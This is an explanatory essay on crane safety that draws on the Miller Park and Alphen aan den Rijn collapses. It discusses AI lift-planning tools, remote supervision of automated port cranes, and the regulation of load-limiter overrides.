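Watts also knew what had happened to his predecessor, Milo Bengston. Lampson had taken Bengston off the site after Mitsubishi asked it to several times. In sworn testimony reported in CBS News' *Crane Sinking Before Collapse* (1999), Bengston said Mitsubishi officials had stopped him 10 or 12 times from ordering gravel to firm up the ground. Lampson's president said the removal should not have frightened Watts, because Bengston had kept his job with the company, but Watts may still have seen it as a warning.

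On the morning of the lift, Watts saw cracks opening in the ground as the crane sank. He moved the crane to firmer ground and changed the route, but he kept his concern to himself, partly because he was already moving the crane away. The new route required a higher lift, which probably meant stronger wind.

About 45 minutes before the lift, Mitsubishi's field supervisor thought it was too windy, and its safety superintendent, Wayne Noel, testified that he had brought up the wind with Grotlisch twice that afternoon. Noel had told everyone at the morning meeting that anyone could stop the lift for any reason, and the company later relied on that statement in court. The families replied that workers with children to support would not risk their jobs by contradicting a supervisor.

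I find the families' reply more convincing, because even Watts, who was in charge of the lift, felt unable to stop it. Stopping would have been easier if the plan had set a limit of 11.5 miles an hour. Anyone who saw 17 on the gauge could then have pointed to the limit without arguing that an experienced manager was being reckless.

### Alphen aan den Rijn: a plan with no margin

In August 2015, two mobile cranes on separate barges tried to lift a new deck onto the Queen Juliana Bridge in Alphen aan den Rijn. KHL's *Bridge lift doomed from the planning stage* (2016) gives their capacities as 400 and 700 tonnes. As the deck began to move, the smaller crane's barge tilted so far that the crane's mast failed. The crane fell and dragged the deck down, and the deck pulled over the larger crane. Both cranes and the deck landed on homes and shops.

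The crane company Peinemann and the barge company had prepared the lift. The Dutch Safety Board's *Lifting accident Alphen aan den Rijn* concluded that the smaller crane's barge was too unstable before work began, so the lift would have ended the same way even if it had been carried out without error. The plan loaded the cranes to as much as 100% of their rated capacity and made no allowance for wind or the cranes' own movement, and there was no plan for shifting ballast water to correct a tilt.

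A crane on a barge is difficult to judge because a small tilt can make itself worse. Suppose a 100-tonne load hangs from a boom tip 40 metres above the deck of a barge. If the barge tilts by one degree, the tip moves about 0.7 metres sideways and the load follows, which adds 70 tonne-metres of tipping effect. Suppose the water pushes back with 100 tonne-metres for each degree. Then

tilt in degrees = outside push / (100 − 70).

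A gust of 30 tonne-metres tilts the barge by one degree. But a real boom also bends. If it bends by another 0.2 metres for each degree of tilt, the tipping effect rises to 90 and the same gust tilts the barge by three degrees. If it bends by 0.3 metres, the two effects cancel and the barge has no stability left.

The figures are invented, but ORCA Offshore, which helped the Board investigate the accident, found that the cranes' flexibility accounted for much of the real instability and that nobody had allowed for it. A person on the quay could not have seen this. A reviewer might have missed it too, because according to the investigators' technical paper, published by ORCA Offshore, there were no guidelines for assessing the risk of capsizing with a land crane on a flat pontoon, and ordinary barge stability requirements were not enough.

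The crane company's own account, by van de Werken in *Lessons Learned*, says outside investigators found that there had been no outside review of the plan, no check of the calculation, and no last check before the lift. The investigators traced the missing last check partly to poorly defined roles, which suggests it was unclear whose approval the lift needed. They also named excessive work pressure and many changes during preparation.

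The evidence of doubts is less personal than at Miller Park. The Board found that signs of limited stability appeared during the preparation, but that neither company made the necessary changes. Both had little experience of two-crane lifts on water and treated this one as routine. They thought the plan would work if everyone was careful and adjusted the ballast in time, but the barge was too unstable for care during the lift to be enough.

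Australian crane companies face pressure similar to that on the Dutch company. In *Crane safety in construction*, a study based partly on industry interviews, Lingard, Cooke and colleagues (2019) found that deadlines reduce the time for planning lifts and that fixed-price contracts encourage crane companies to work fast. The experts they consulted recommended visiting the site before planning the lift.

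Peinemann's remedies included five working days' notice for a lift plan, a formal go or no-go decision, and three people to check critical lifts. The notice period probably helps most against work pressure. Three people could still have missed the bending of the cranes if they had all used a method designed for firm ground, so at least one reviewer has to know whether the method suits the job.

### Who is within reach of the load

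Even a correct calculation would not have settled whether anyone should have been near these lifts. The three ironworkers at Miller Park were in a basket hanging about 90 metres up because they had to help guide the roof section into place and bolt it down. One of the three had decided to join as the other two were boarding. NIOSH suggested using cameras and position-measuring instruments so that fewer people are needed in baskets, and limiting observers to those the lift requires.

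Earlier that day, the section had hung at the wrong angle. Lowering it and rigging it again would have taken two to four hours, so Watts had ironworkers attach a concrete counterweight to it while it hung a few metres above the ground. A forklift driver then worked underneath it for about half an hour. The section didn't fall, but the driver was at serious risk during that time.

Some of the ethical choices were made long before the day of the lift. Building the roof in large sections on the ground reduced the number of lifts from several hundred to between 20 and 30 and spared workers a lot of time at height, but each lift used more of the crane's reserve capacity. NIOSH argued that smaller sections, at 75 to 85% of capacity, would have made the lifts significantly safer and kept the advantages of working on the ground. By the morning of 14 July, the supervisor could still postpone the lift,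 but it was too late to choose a smaller roof section.

The residents in Alphen had even less say. They were not being paid to work near a crane, and many may not have known that one could reach their homes if it fell. The Board reports that nobody was hurt and calls this miraculous, while KHL reports one injury. Asking residents to leave for the day would have been a small nuisance compared with the risk of a crane falling on their homes.

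The factual mistake probably made the ethical one more likely, because emptying a street seems excessive to someone who believes the lift is routine. A supervisor can guard against this by assuming the crane will fall, drawing the area the boom and load could hit, and checking who is inside it. This takes only a map and the length of the boom, and doesn't require estimating how likely a collapse is.

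### When software makes the plan

Planning software can now recommend how to make a lift, as well as draw the crane and look up its capacity. Grover, a safety adviser in British Columbia, writes in the 2026 trade article *Lifting smarter with AI* that Liebherr's Crane Planner 2.0 and A1A Software's 3D Lift Plan can run thousands of simulations and suggest crane set-ups, rigging and load paths that a person might overlook. He welcomes these tools but warns of automation bias. He notes that experienced operators may be sceptical of the tools while younger workers may trust them too much, and he doubts that fully autonomous lifts will ever become the norm. He wants the crane to stay still unless the human team agrees that the lift is safe, whatever the computer recommends.

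The Miller Park collapse is a fairly good argument for the software. A computer can do the missing wind calculation in almost no time, and a program that required it before producing a plan would have forced someone to enter the roof section's dimensions. The program could also have asked Lampson whether the calculation existed, a question a person might be too embarrassed to ask.

But Miller Park also shows why human agreement is a weak safeguard by itself. The team there agreed at about eleven in the morning, but the plan was still missing a number that everyone needed. Grover asks riggers to validate the computer's diagrams against conditions in the field. That check would catch a new scaffold or the wrong shackle, but not a wrong weight or untested ground, because riggers can't see either problem.

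Running thousands of simulations doesn't help if they all use the same wrong input. If someone enters a ground strength of 200 kPa and the true value is 100, every simulation will rate the 2-metre mat as adequate. At Alphen, a program that treated the cranes as rigid could have compared any number of lifting positions and overstated the barge's stability in all of them. The supervisor needs to see where each input came from, such as whether the weight is from a load cell or a drawing, and which forces the program has left out.

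There is no well-known study of how often reviewers find errors in AI-generated lift plans. Grover's warning about automation bias is reasonable given the experiments on doctors, but it is not a measurement. Lift supervisors might do better than surgeons because they can redo the calculations.

Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment in which they give lift supervisors 40 plans, 10 of them wrong, and measure what share of the wrong plans the supervisors catch and what share of the sound ones they reject. Some of the wrong plans should contain errors visible on the page, such as a radius that doesn't match the crane's load chart. Others should look complete but rest on a ground strength that nobody has tested or a wind limit that ignores the load. Supervisors would probably catch more of the visible errors. To catch the others, they would have to ask for a test result or a calculation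 that the plan doesn't contain, so the researchers should let them request more information and record what they ask for.

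## Automated cranes watched from a control room

A lift supervisor who doubts a plan can ask for another calculation while the load is still on the lorry. The person in a port's control room, called a remote operator, also has to judge a crane that is already moving and mostly operating itself. They watch it through cameras that may be in another country, perhaps while five other cranes need attention.

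Containers are easier to automate than concrete panels because they come in a few standard sizes. A port crane lowers a frame called a spreader onto the container, and the spreader locks on mechanically. Lourakis and Pateraki's *Computer vision for increasing safety in container handling operations* describes quay cranes, which move containers between ship and shore, as among the most accident-prone machines in ports. Automated yards reduce the danger by fencing people out. Their cranes can find the stacks with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Port Strategy's *Next-gen sensors power crane optimisation* describes a system that continuously updates a model of the stacks' heights so that the crane can adjust its spreader as it travels.

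### A crane that watches for people

The European research project MOSES, which ran from 2020 to 2023, developed a crane for small harbours, where there may be no fence and anyone might walk across the dock. The crane would ride on an unmanned ship and unload containers at ports that have no crane of their own. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed the system with the crane maker MacGregor. TNO's *Autonomous detection and moving of containers optimises the European Short Sea Supply Chain* (2023) describes the plan for a shore control centre where several operators would handle several ships at once.

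The software that interprets the dock is the subject of a paper by ter Haar, Ruis and van Manen (2024), *A 3D World Interpreter System for Safe Autonomous Crane Operation*. A job runs like this:

1. The crane turns slowly while lidar and cameras scan the dock. The software builds a height map and marks each object as a 20-foot container or an area to avoid.
2. The remote operator compares the resulting 3D model with the work order. The number of containers may be wrong, or the map may lack an area that the crane should avoid.
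3. The crane moves the containers, and the model on the operator's screen moves with it. The screen shows the weight of the current container, and an error appears if its identity number doesn't match the order.
4. Throughout, detection programs search the camera pictures for people and vehicles. If they find one within 50 metres, the crane makes an emergency stop.
5. The operator looks at the latest pictures and presses a button to let the crane continue.

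From the crane's height, a person may cover as few as 10 pixels, so the researchers trained the detector largely on drone photographs, most of them of Chinese cities. Early versions mistook shadows on snow and sunlight on water for objects, and missed people in the helmets and high-visibility clothing that dock workers wear. Adding pictures from wilderness and building sites helped. The final detector reached the top of the leaderboard for VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. The leaderboard ranks detectors by average precision, which summarises the trade-off between missed objects and false detections over a range of settings. A port would still need to know how many people the detector misses at the setting its crane uses.

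The researchers tried the emergency stop twice on a real crane in Örnsköldsvik, Sweden. Both times the software detected a person as soon as they came into the camera's view, and the crane stopped with more than 7 metres to spare. Stopping took 3.5 seconds in one test and 2.6 in the other, and the crane spent most of that time slowing down. Two successes are thin evidence, and the crane stood on firm ground in daylight, without the waves that would move a ship. Riviera's *Trio of EU funded projects drive cargo automation forward* reports that MacGregor's demonstration included incorrectly placed containers and a person entering the safety zone.

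The restart in step 5 is probably the operator's hardest judgement. Suppose a docker walks into view, the crane stops, and the docker steps behind a container. The software can keep a red box on the screen for a short time after it stops detecting the person. In one test, ter Haar and colleagues set this time to one second. After that, the box disappears whether the docker has left the dock or is standing where the container is about to land. The operator needs to know where the docker went, but can't tell from an empty picture.

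### Planning the path, then the timing

On a building site, a crane has to move loads around a structure that changes every day. In *Design and Simulation of Time-energy Optimal Anti-swing Trajectory Planner for Autonomous Tower Cranes*, Dutta and Cai (2024) plan each lift in two stages. First, their group's existing software finds a path around the obstacles in a digital model of the site. The path is a series of single movements, such as hoisting the load, turning the crane's arm (the jib) or running the trolley along it. The new planner then sets the position, speed and acceleration over time for each movement. It tries to balance time and energy, limits the load's swing during the movement, and aims to leave no swing at the end.

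The timing matters because the trolley pulls the load only through a rope. For small swings, the planner's equation for the trolley is

Lα″ + a + gα = 0,

where L is the length of the rope, α its angle from the vertical, α″ the acceleration of that angle, a the acceleration of the trolley and g gravity.

A load on 30 metres of rope swings back and forth once every 11 seconds. If the trolley accelerates at 0.2 metres per second squared for 5.5 seconds, it reaches 1.1 metres per second but leaves the load swinging 1.2 metres either way. If it accelerates half as hard for the full 11 seconds, it reaches the same speed and the load hangs straight again, having lagged by at most 0.6 metres. The real planner uses smoother curves than these. Both movements follow the same line on the screen, but a one-metre gap beside a scaffold would be wide enough only for the second. A supervisor who approves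 the line therefore needs to see how wide a strip the load will sweep.

Dutta and Cai tested the planner in simulation. Their model treats the load as a single point and assumes no strong wind, but a concrete panel catches the wind and can twist. The planner works out the timetable in advance, so whatever controls the crane during the lift, or the person watching, has to deal with gusts.

Some systems also change the path during the lift. *Intelligent Lifting Systems Based on Digital Operators, Conductors and Supervisors* (2026) describes software that takes over much of the work of three people. The "digital supervisor" chooses where the crane stands and plans the whole lift. The "digital conductor" uses cameras and lidar to detect obstacles, and plans a new local path if one comes too close. The "digital operator" turns the path into crane movements. People monitor the system and can take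 over in an emergency.

When a crane replans its path, the person who approved the original hasn't approved the new one. A detour round a parked lorry could take the load over a footpath, and the software might count that as a success because there was no collision. One remedy would be for the supervisor to approve a corridor instead of a line. The crane could then replan freely inside the corridor but would have to stop and contact the supervisor before leaving it.

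### What the operator loses and gains

A driver in a cab can hear a motor straining and feel a jolt when a sling slips. A remote operator gets neither cue unless someone has installed a sensor for it, and also loses the direct view and much of the sense of depth. In the Swedish trial, the operator sat 1,500 kilometres away in the Netherlands, connected by a mobile link. To save data, the system sent frequent position reports but only low-resolution snapshots at a low frame rate. Such images can make it hard to tell whether a load is swinging or a person is walking.

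But the view from a cab is often bad as well. A tower-crane driver may be unable to see a load behind a building, and depends on a signaller with a radio. A control room can combine views from cameras mounted where nobody could stand. In the Swedish trial, a camera at the tip of the jib could look down between the containers, and it picked up a third person whom the camera at the crane's base had missed. The camera positions need some thought, though. Kalmar's *Being there* says the crane maker tried more than 120 placements in virtual reality over two days before settling on an arrangement for one remote-controlled yard crane. Leaving the cab can also spare operators a good deal of stress, according to CORDIS's *No crane, no gain*.

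The 3D model may be the most misleading thing on the operator's screen, because it shows only the people that the software has detected. If the detector misses a docker, the crane doesn't stop and the docker doesn't appear in the model, so the dock looks empty to the operator. The operator can spot the mistake only in the camera pictures, so these should be in view all the time, not just when an alarm prompts someone to ask for them.

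A monitoring system can detect a person or load correctly but get the position wrong. *Learning-based safety lifting monitoring system for cranes on construction sites* (Chen, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a camera and a lidar on a tripod beside the spot where a tower crane picks up prefabricated building modules. An alarm sounds if anyone is inside a cylindrical danger zone around the module, and the crane driver receives the video. The researchers built the system from pictures of 37 lifts and hope that it will let sites use fewer signallers, or none. Its position estimates were off by an average of 0.78 metres for people and 1.56 metres for modules.

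If the alarm is meant to sound when someone is within 6 metres of the module's centre, and both errors are average and point away from each other, a worker at 6 metres appears to be 8.3 metres away. To detect that worker, the alarm zone would need a radius of 8.3 metres. This would nearly double its area and set off more alarms for people who were in no danger. An error of half a metre hardly matters in an empty yard, but on a crowded site a signaller who can see both the worker and the module may well judge the gap better than the alarm system.

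### How far a load travels before it stops

A load hanging 40 metres from the centre of a tower crane that turns at half a revolution a minute moves at

2π × 40 × 0.5 / 60 ≈ 2.1 metres a second.

If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice a person and press the stop, the load travels about 3.1 metres before the crane begins to brake. Half a second of delay on the video link would add another metre.

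Braking also adds distance. If the jib slows evenly over three seconds, the load moves a further 3.1 metres before the jib stops, then swings about 3.2 metres past that point if it hangs on 30 metres of rope. In total, the load travels roughly 9.5 metres from the moment the person came into view. The crane could avoid the swing by braking gently over 11 seconds, but the load would then travel nearly 15 metres in all, so an emergency stop has to let the load swing to keep the distance shorter.

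Software reacts faster than the operator. The Swedish system processed seven images a second and had to detect a person in two consecutive images, which takes about 0.3 seconds. At the speed in this example, the load would move 0.6 metres in that time, compared with 3.1 metres while the operator reacts, and the total stopping distance would shrink to about 7 metres. So the automatic stop has to be the main protection against hitting someone who walks into the load's path. The remote operator is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a misplaced container, and for deciding when it is safe to restart.

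These delays belong in the crane's specifications. The European standard on anti-collision systems for tower cranes lists updating time and crane response time as mandatory information, according to iTeh Standards' *Tower cranes*. A site that adds a remote operator should also measure the operator's response time, late in a shift.

### Six cranes and one operator

Remote operation saves money mainly if one person can look after several cranes. Suppose six cranes each call for help five times an hour, and each call takes 90 seconds. The operator is then busy for

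6 × 5 × 90 / 3,600 = 75% of the time.

This workload leaves the operator 15 minutes in every hour, but if the calls come at random, roughly two in three will arrive while the operator is dealing with another crane. Those 15 minutes also have to cover all the watching not prompted by a call, which comes to two and a half minutes per crane per hour. For the other 57 and a half minutes, nobody is watching a given crane except in response to its calls. At seven calls an hour from each crane, the work would take 63 minutes in every hour and the queue would keep growing.

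Calls are unlikely to be spread evenly. Low sun or fog can confuse the detectors on all six cranes in the same half-hour, when the pictures are also hardest to read. An operator who falls behind can catch up by spending 60 seconds on each call instead of 90, and the easiest step to shorten is looking around before pressing the restart button. If most stops turn out to be false alarms, shortening this check will seem harmless for a long time.

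The designers of the MOSES control centre did not expect operators to follow every ship at once. Their support software was meant to assess risk continuously and show detail only when an operator needed it, so that someone turning to an unfamiliar scene could quickly understand it. This is sensible, but a port would still have to measure how long that takes. If the operator needs 40 seconds to understand the scene, the crane must be able to hold its load safely for at least 40 seconds plus the time the call waits in the queue.

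### How well people step in

Published studies of remote operators at working container terminals are few, so the evidence on how people perform comes from smaller machines and simulators.

The most encouraging result comes from *Semi-autonomous Teleoperation using Differential Flatness of a Crane Robot for Aircraft In-Wing Inspection* (Marquette, Schultz and colleagues, 2024), in which twelve people used a joystick to move a hanging camera over a pipe and inspect three fasteners. The collision rate was 33% with ordinary manual control and zero with semi-automatic control, which also reduced the average time from 63 to 51 seconds. The software smoothed the camera's movements to prevent swing. If an obstacle lay on the straight line between the camera and the point the person was steering it towards, the software moved the target to 8 centimetres short of the obstacle.

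The "crane" in this trial was a small robot that crawls inside an aircraft wing, with a 225-gram camera hanging from less than a metre of line. A load on such a short line swings back and forth in under two seconds. On 30 metres of rope it takes 11 seconds, so a real crane driver has to think much further ahead. The software also had the pipe's exact position. The trial is good evidence that a computer can keep a load out of places someone has marked on a map, and this would probably help on a real crane. It doesn't show what happens when something is missing from the map, such as a scaffold put up the day before. The participants also steered the whole time, so they never had to watch the machine work on its own and notice that it was going wrong.

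Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied a task closer to supervision. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot covered.

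The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled, while the 5 experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. The robot covered more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no clear difference. Novices were about as confident as the experienced operators (7.0 against 6.8 out of 10), while the 11 intermediates, whose help worked better than the novices', rated their confidence at only 4.2. Eight people's ratings were missing. A port manager would therefore learn very little from asking new operators whether they felt ready.

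In one tunnel the robot did better without human help. Its mistake came late, when it chose a passage it had already explored. This didn't look like a fault because the robot kept driving, and only a few people noticed. A crane that smoothly carries the wrong container would be similarly hard to catch by watching, which is a good reason for the Swedish crane's automatic check of identity numbers.

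Five experts are very few, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The larger problem in applying the study to cranes is that waiting is more dangerous. A robot stuck against a tunnel wall loses some time, but a load moving at 2.1 metres a second covers 21 metres in the ten seconds that the researchers allowed before they counted the robot as needing help. With a crane, the experts' patience would be dangerous, and the novices' quick reaction would be right as long as they only stopped the load. The study's finding that stopping early and choosing the next move well are separate skills probably does apply to cranes. A new operator could be allowed to stop any crane but have to call a colleague before redirecting it.

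Most participants preferred the robot to alert them when it needed help. That suits an operator watching six cranes, but the operator gets no alert about any fault the crane can't detect.

### What a supervisor could have seen

No well-known official investigation covers an accident in which a crane was working automatically while someone supervised it from a control room. The Milwaukee and Alphen reports are about drivers and lift plans. A familiar hazard at container terminals suggests what such an investigation would have to establish.

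Locks hold a container to the lorry that carries it. If the lorry driver forgets to release one, the crane lifts the lorry along with the container, sometimes with the driver inside. Someone nearby would see the wheels leave the ground and shout. A remote operator would see this only if a camera was aimed at the wheels and its picture was on the screen. The operator might also notice from the load reading. If the container should weigh 20 tonnes and the reading climbs to 23, the crane is lifting something else too, but the operator has no reason to worry about a reading of 23 unless the expected weight is shown beside it.

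Investigators would therefore need to know which pictures were on the screen, when the first sign appeared, and how many other cranes were waiting for the same operator. They would also need the hoisting speed, because it determines how far the lorry rises before the operator stops the lift. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the lorry rises 75 centimetres at half a metre a second, but only 7.5 centimetres at a tenth of that speed.

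Builders in Hong Kong have a rule that Chen and colleagues describe as "3-3-3": stay 3 metres away from the load, lift it 0.3 metres, and wait 3 seconds before going on. An automated crane could also pause at the start of every lift, while its software compares the weight with the order and checks that the lorry's wheels are still on the ground. A remote operator who was watching would have three seconds to look as well, twice the reaction time in the example.

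## Overriding a crane's load limiter

An automated crane that pauses at the start of a lift compares the load's weight with the order once, but a load limiter checks throughout the lift whether the crane can carry the load. Many cranes with a driver in the cab also have a limiter. If the load is too heavy for its position, the limiter blocks some of the crane's movements, and someone has to decide whether to override it.

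### How a limiter estimates the load

A telescopic crane typically has sensors for the length and angle of its boom and for the pressure in the hydraulic cylinder that holds the boom up. The length and angle give the radius. If the boom has length L and angle θ, and its pivot lies a distance c behind the crane's centre of rotation,

radius = L cos θ − c.

A 40-metre boom at 63.3 degrees, with its pivot 2 metres behind the crane's centre of rotation, puts the hook at a radius of 16 metres. A one-degree error in the measured angle would change the calculated radius by about 0.6 metres. The boom also bends under load, which moves the hook further out, so the software has to add a correction.

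The cylinder pressure gives the combined turning effect of the boom and the load about the pivot. Suppose this is 240 tonne-metres and the boom accounts for 64 of them. The hook is 18 metres from the pivot, so

load = (240 − 64) / 18 ≈ 9.8 tonnes.

The limiter then looks up the load chart for the crane's set-up. In the earlier example, the chart allowed 10.3 tonnes at 16 metres, so the display would read 95%. One maker's manual, manualedistruzioni.it's *Moment Limiter (Overload Detector)*, describes an alarm that bleeps from 90% and an automatic stop when the crane is overloaded. After a stop, the manual forbids the driver to lower or extend the boom, raise the hook or turn the crane. Lowering or extending the boom would increase the radius and make the overload worse.

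Suppose the factory cast the concrete panel two centimetres too thick, which adds nearly 0.9 tonnes. If capacity falls evenly between the chart's figures for 14 and 16 metres, the limiter stops the crane at a radius of about 15.7 metres. The panel then hangs 30 centimetres short of its place, and everyone on the floor can see how close it is. Finishing the lift would take the crane to about 104% of its capacity.

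### What the limiter doesn't measure

Most of the factors a load limiter doesn't account for make the lift more dangerous than the display indicates, yet people who override a limiter often think its limits are too strict.

The November 2025 draft of the next edition of EN 13000, the European standard for mobile cranes, assumes that the crane stands on a firm and level surface (iTeh Standards, *Cranes*). A limiter reading of 95% therefore doesn't show whether the ground will hold. If one outrigger starts to sink, the radius may grow, and even a limiter that registers the change can't predict whether the ground will keep giving way.

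The draft also sets a minimum allowance for wind on the load, equal to 1.2 square metres of effective area (the area facing the wind multiplied by the drag coefficient) per tonne. The panel in the lift plan has 2.4 square metres per tonne, twice the allowance. If the chart's wind limit is 14 metres a second, the panel reaches the allowed force per tonne at 14 × √(1.2 / 2.4), or about 9.9 metres a second. When wind pushes a load outwards, a limiter may register some of the force as extra weight, but a crosswind bends the boom sideways and hardly changes the cylinder pressure.

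The limiter can also use the wrong chart. If the driver enters the outriggers as fully extended when they are only half out, the display still reads 95% for the original 9.8-tonne load. If the correct chart allows 6 tonnes, the true figure is 163%. CEN's *Cranes* (2013), a draft amendment from the European standards body, introduced outrigger monitoring for this risk. The crane maker Liebherr describes the version adopted in 2014 as a warning. *European standards call for change in crane electronics* (Sowman, 2013) reports that Tim Watson, a consultant who helped draft the amendment, expected drivers to be able to cancel the warning. A driver might reasonably do so if the outriggers are unevenly extended but the boom only has to swing over the well-supported side.

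Limiters sometimes fail as well. In 2013, CEN's working group found that mobile cranes could not meet the target reliability for their safety controls with the components then on the market, mainly because the controls had to process so many signals at once. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Bulletin No. 134 Overloading of bridge and gantry cranes* describes a semi-gantry crane that kept hoisting until its display showed around 140%. The crane was lifting part of a rock crusher that was still partially attached to its supports, so it was pulling against more than the part's weight.

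### Good and bad reasons to override

The clearest reason to override a limiter is a fault in the limiter. Youdale (2009) reports in *Amending EN 13000* that Hans-Dieter Willim of Liebherr gave the example of a broken angle sensor. The crew must still be able to bring the crane back to a safe position. Willim's other example was a girder whose weight someone has miscalculated. When workers cut it free from a structure, the crane suddenly carries the whole girder, and the driver has to get it to the ground. Drivers may also need an override to assemble the crane, or to escape a deadlock, in which the limiter blocks the movements that would bring the crane back within its limits.

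Planned overload tests are another exception, but they are becoming less common. *Overload Testing of Mobile Cranes* (2011), from the European crane makers' association FEM, argues against regular tests because each one shortens the crane's life and can miss existing cracks. Singapore now requires overload tests only before a crane's first registration or when a new owner re-registers it, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *FAQs for Circular on Test and Examination Requirements for Statutory Lifting Equipment*.

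The bad reasons for overriding a limiter are more ordinary. In KHL's *EN 13000 crane accident reduction* (2015), Søren Jansen, director of ESTA, a European association of crane and heavy-transport companies, says drivers overloaded cranes to help a customer, because they distrusted the indicator, or because they believed the crane could lift more than its load chart allowed.

A driver who believes the crane can lift more than its chart allows is often partly right, which makes the belief dangerous. Charts commonly set the capacity at 75% or 85% of the load that would tip the crane. A crane with an 85% chart would tip at about 118% of its rated capacity, in still air on firm, level ground. A driver who has lifted 105% several times without trouble has learned only that wind, slope and swing did not use up the remaining margin on those days. At some positions the boom's strength sets the limit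 instead, and the boom may fail before the crane begins to tip.

Suppose putting the panel back on the lorry costs £500 in lost time and a collapse would cost £5 million. In purely financial terms, overriding the limiter is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a collapse by less than one in 10,000. Nobody can judge a chance that small by looking at a panel, and the acceptable increase in risk would be even smaller if the calculation included harm to the people underneath.

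### How Europe moved the key

The first edition of EN 13000, from 2004, allowed a device for bypassing the limiter, and Germany formally objected. The European Commission's *Standardisation Mandate Given to the European Committee for Standardisation* (2006) required CEN to find a technical solution to foreseeable misuse of such devices. A crane built to a European standard of this kind is normally presumed to meet the legal safety requirements, but the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 October 2006* (2006) excluded the clauses on the limiter from that presumption.

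The crane makers then helped to develop a replacement for the key that switched off all the limiter's cut-outs. Crane Briefing's *EN 13000 and the rated capacity limiter* (2008) reports the proposal. Makers and users from several countries later suggested a compromise that would have kept an emergency override within the driver's reach. KHL's *EN 13000:2010 amendment* (2010) summarises the rules that followed, which applied to new cranes in Europe from May 2010.

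| | Makers' proposal, 2008 | Suggested compromise, 2009 | Standard, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency override | Outside the cab | In the cab, for one operation | Key outside the cab |
| Button for deadlocks | Up to 110% of the chart | Kept in the cab | Some further capacity |
| Speed | 15% of normal in a deadlock | Full speed in an emergency | Reduced |
| Record | Data logger | Data logger and a written report | Data logger |

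The strongest opposition came from the Specialized Carriers & Rigging Association, an American trade body. Its representative, Robert Weiss, told a 2009 meeting covered by Youdale that Americans regarded limiters as aids to the driver, who stayed in control. American standards gave verified weights and measured radii precedence over the indicator. That is sensible if someone has verified the weight, but a driver who trusts a drawing over the limiter could use the same argument to justify placing the overweight panel.

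Weiss also argued that slow movement would trap a driver in an emergency. A hoist that normally lowers a load at half a metre a second would take 40 seconds to bring it down 20 metres, but nearly four and a half minutes at 15% of that speed. Marco De Capitani, who helped write the changes, replied in *EN 13000 changes allow safe lowering* that the limiter blocks only dangerous movements, so the driver can always lower the load at normal speed.

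De Capitani's reply covers a load with clear ground beneath it. It helps less if the load hangs over a roof and has to move outwards first. Youdale also reports that some hydraulic cranes can't slow each movement separately, so an override slows every movement by reducing the pump's output. On such a crane, a driver would do better to lower the load before using the override.

Low speed also reduces the extra pull on the crane when a descending load stops. A load descending at half a metre a second that stops in half a second briefly pulls with about 10% more than its weight. At 15% of that speed and with the same stopping time, the extra is about 1.5%. A crane loaded to 104% of its rated capacity would therefore briefly carry about 114% in the first case and 106% in the second.

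The deadlock button in the makers' association's 2008 proposal allowed 110%, enough for the overweight panel, which needs only 104%. Unless the software could distinguish escaping a deadlock from finishing a lift, a patient driver could have used the button to put the panel in place, even though the association claimed that the proposal would prevent any misuse of the override to increase capacity. Only the slow movement and the data logger would have deterred the driver.

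### Accidents with missing, broken or silenced warnings

In an accident described by the Irish builders' federation, CIF (2024), someone had overridden a mobile crane's external sirens or lights, which warn people nearby of an overload. The lift plan covered work in and around a lift shaft. That morning the crew also began unloading bundles of steel bars from a lorry beyond the crane's safe radius, because the state of the road kept the lorry from coming closer. The lift supervisor was not overseeing these lifts.

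The crane overturned with nothing on the hook, because a long boom can tip a crane by its own weight. The boom landed between a trailer and its tractor unit, and the driver fell from the cab and suffered minor injuries. The display in the cab could still warn the driver, but nobody else on site had any sign of an overload.

CIF gives no load percentage. Percentages are easier to find for accidents in which the limiter was missing or broken:

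| Incident | Limiter or warning | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Irish crane, overturned | External warnings overridden | Not given; hook empty when it fell |
| Australian semi-gantry crane | Limiter did not stop the hoist | Around 140% |
| US truck crane, driver killed | No load-moment indicator | About 149% (calculated) |

The US figure comes from CDC's *Equipment Operator Dies Following Crane Overturn Incident*. The crane was lifting two roof girders together, a total load of 7,400 pounds, when its load chart allowed 4,960 over the rear. The accident shows what can happen when nothing stops an overload, though not how often drivers override limiters. Overriding a limiter removes its ability to stop the crane's movements. In Canada, the investigators in WorkSafeBC's *Mobile crane tipped over; no workers injured* (2020) thought that a device with this ability might have prevented a similar accident.

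### Recording every override

Singapore has made it hard to override a mobile crane's load limiter without the override being recorded. Since August 2018, it has required a data logger on most kinds of mobile crane used at work. The Ministry of Manpower's *Data Logger Requirements for Mobile Cranes* (2018) requires the logger to resist tampering and to record data including the time, the set-up, the radius, the permitted and actual loads, and any use of an override key. An examiner may not certify a crane whose logger fails the test.

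With this information, a manager can tell an override during assembly, with no load, from one at 104% with a panel on the hook. But the required list leaves out the driver's identity and the wind speed, both of which a 2012 consultation reposted by Crane Blogger (2012) had proposed. It also leaves out the reason for the override, which someone has to write down separately.

Recording alone did not stop the practice. Fifteen months after the deadline, the Ministry of Manpower's *Do not Bypass or Override Safety Devices of Mobile Cranes* (2019) warned that people were still bypassing limiters without authorisation. The ministry told sites to lock the override keys away and have an authorised person approve each use. The driver and the lifting supervisor must both check at the start of every shift that the override switches are off. Even with approval, no one may use an override to lift more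 than the crane's safe load, except in an official test.

In Europe, the evidence that the new rules changed behaviour comes mostly from the industry. Klaus Meissner, of the crane makers' association, said in 2015 that he knew of no reported accident from exceeding the permitted capacity on a European crane delivered since May 2010. Jansen added that insurers were asking for logger print-outs after accidents and that crane owners were planning jobs more carefully. These claims rest on feedback from members, with no count of cranes or of earlier accidents for comparison. If only two such accidents would have been expected among those cranes under the old design, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none by luck.

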